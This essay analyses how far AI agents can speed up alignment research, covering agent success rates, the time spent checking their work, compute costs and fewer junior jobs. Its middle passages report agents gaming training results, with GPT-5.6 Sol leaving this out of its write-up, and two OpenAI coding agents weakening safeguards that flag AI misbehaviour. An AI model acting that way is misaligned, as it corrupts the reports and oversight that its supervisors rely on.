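*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents at the company completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March. OpenAI warned that better agents might not explain the whole increase, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for watching training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

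A success rate of 46 percent can still save a lot of time, depending on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose that a task would take a person *h* hours, that an agent succeeds with probability *p*, and that explaining the task and checking the result takes *c* hours. If the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails, delegating takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours on average. It therefore saves time only if

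*c* < *ph*.

The table applies this to OpenAI's estimates, using the middle of each range for *h*.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October | Longest worthwhile explaining and checking, March | Same, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 41 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 47 minutes | 126 minutes |

The real limits are probably higher, because a little human help can often turn a failed attempt into a success. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on the longer tasks.

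In alignment, a researcher can quickly confirm that an agent's attack made a model misbehave. Checking a new theory of why models deceive people could take days, so an agent would have to be right very often to be worth using. Agents create extra work even in mathematics, where reviewers can check every step. On October 6 OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

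Checking takes even longer if an agent's report may be misleading. In Epoch's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and GPT-5.6 Sol left this out of its write-up. Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to carefully check all of such an agent's research.

Agents can also interfere with safety measures. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards for flagging bad behavior by AI. Supervisors therefore have to check what agents change as well as what they report.

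### Intelligence or institutions?

Some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, when AI is capable enough to do it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), rejects their assumption that a lack of AI capability holds alignment research back and that the research will therefore speed up as models become more dangerous. The paper argues that the main barriers are structural and that useful automation depends on building up institutions.

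During Apollo, NASA needed its own engineers to judge its contractors' work, which supports the point about institutions. Building such a staff takes time. The UK AI Security Institute has taken about three years to assemble just over 100 technical people. An organization that waited until the critical period to recruit people to direct and check its agents would probably still be recruiting when the period ended.

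Wen and colleagues make the best opposing case. They say that alignment has far more promising directions than researchers, and that agents can take over the well-specified problems, leaving people free to work on vaguer ones. To get beyond problems that can be scored, they propose having agents find a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models. People could then use that method to train agents for research that they can't easily grade.

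This would remove an important barrier, but the method that did so well in the laboratory has not yet been shown to work in general. Wen and colleagues also expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit, which is work for experienced people. Chen and colleagues cite a related warning that an automated researcher could be dangerous on problems where flawed human judgment lets its errors pass. The ICML paper therefore seems right about the next few years, but it may be wrong about later models if they become good at designing tests people have reason to trust.

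Agents could also speed up alignment research without helping it catch up, because capabilities researchers use them too. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks (range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. If agents doubled the speed of both kinds of research, alignment researchers would have half as long before AI reached any given level, so they would finish only as much work by then as they would have without agents. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, warns that automation could advance capabilities faster than developers can build and test safeguards.

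Labs could change this balance by giving safety researchers a larger share of their computing power, which would be much quicker than retraining people. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The computing power going to training experiments on models of that class fell by 59 percent in the following week, and experiments on other models took up most of what was freed. Competition would still discourage labs from shifting computing power to safety, just as it discourages them from moving staff.

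Organizations outside the labs would have to buy the computing power for their agents. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents would have cost a customer $2,400 a day. At that rate, agents for all of the roughly 1,100 full-time technical safety staff would cost $660 million over a year of 250 working days, more than safety funders gave to the whole field in 2025.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

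Most technical organizations that MATS interviewed expected people who can create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Over two to five years, organizations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. This would reverse their current preference for people who can run experiments quickly.

Employers base this on their experience with software, where senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to fix, while junior engineers often accept the code and somebody has to rewrite it later. These forecasts date from late 2025, and MATS had not checked how accurate the forecasts in its 2024 report were. However, researchers found in 2026 that agents could do the engineering but lacked judgment, which fits the prediction.

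In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them. If the same were true in alignment, giving agents to 1,100 people who had none would be like hiring about 730 more. That is probably too optimistic, because many safety researchers already use agents and some of their work is harder to check.

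A three-year program to add 5,000 people could therefore hire fewer beginners and spend some of the savings on computing. About 3,900 of its hires would have needed close supervision, and agents could do part of the work planned for them. The program would need its 1,900 experienced recruits at least as much as it would without agents, because somebody has to give the agents good problems and check their answers.

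Hiring fewer beginners now would also mean fewer supervisors later. If training takes three years and each supervisor trains one new supervisor every two years instead of one a year, the number of supervisors would grow by 30 percent a year instead of 47 percent. Individual employers have little reason to prevent this, since the researchers they train may leave for other organizations. Funders might have to pay for junior positions to train researchers, even where an agent could do the work more cheaply.

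Beginners may also find other useful work. Both of Anthropic's experiments came at least partly out of its fellowship program, so some of the people learning alignment research were building and testing the agents that might replace junior staff. OpenAI has kept adding people. Its measure of staff effort on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September. The company linked the increase to new hires, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

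A newcomer who starts alignment research in January 2027 and takes three years to become a supervisor will be ready in January 2030, almost two years after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Similarly, NASA's first doctoral fellows finished just as the space workforce peaked. But if OpenAI is late, or its system still needs people to judge the results, alignment research will badly need those supervisors.
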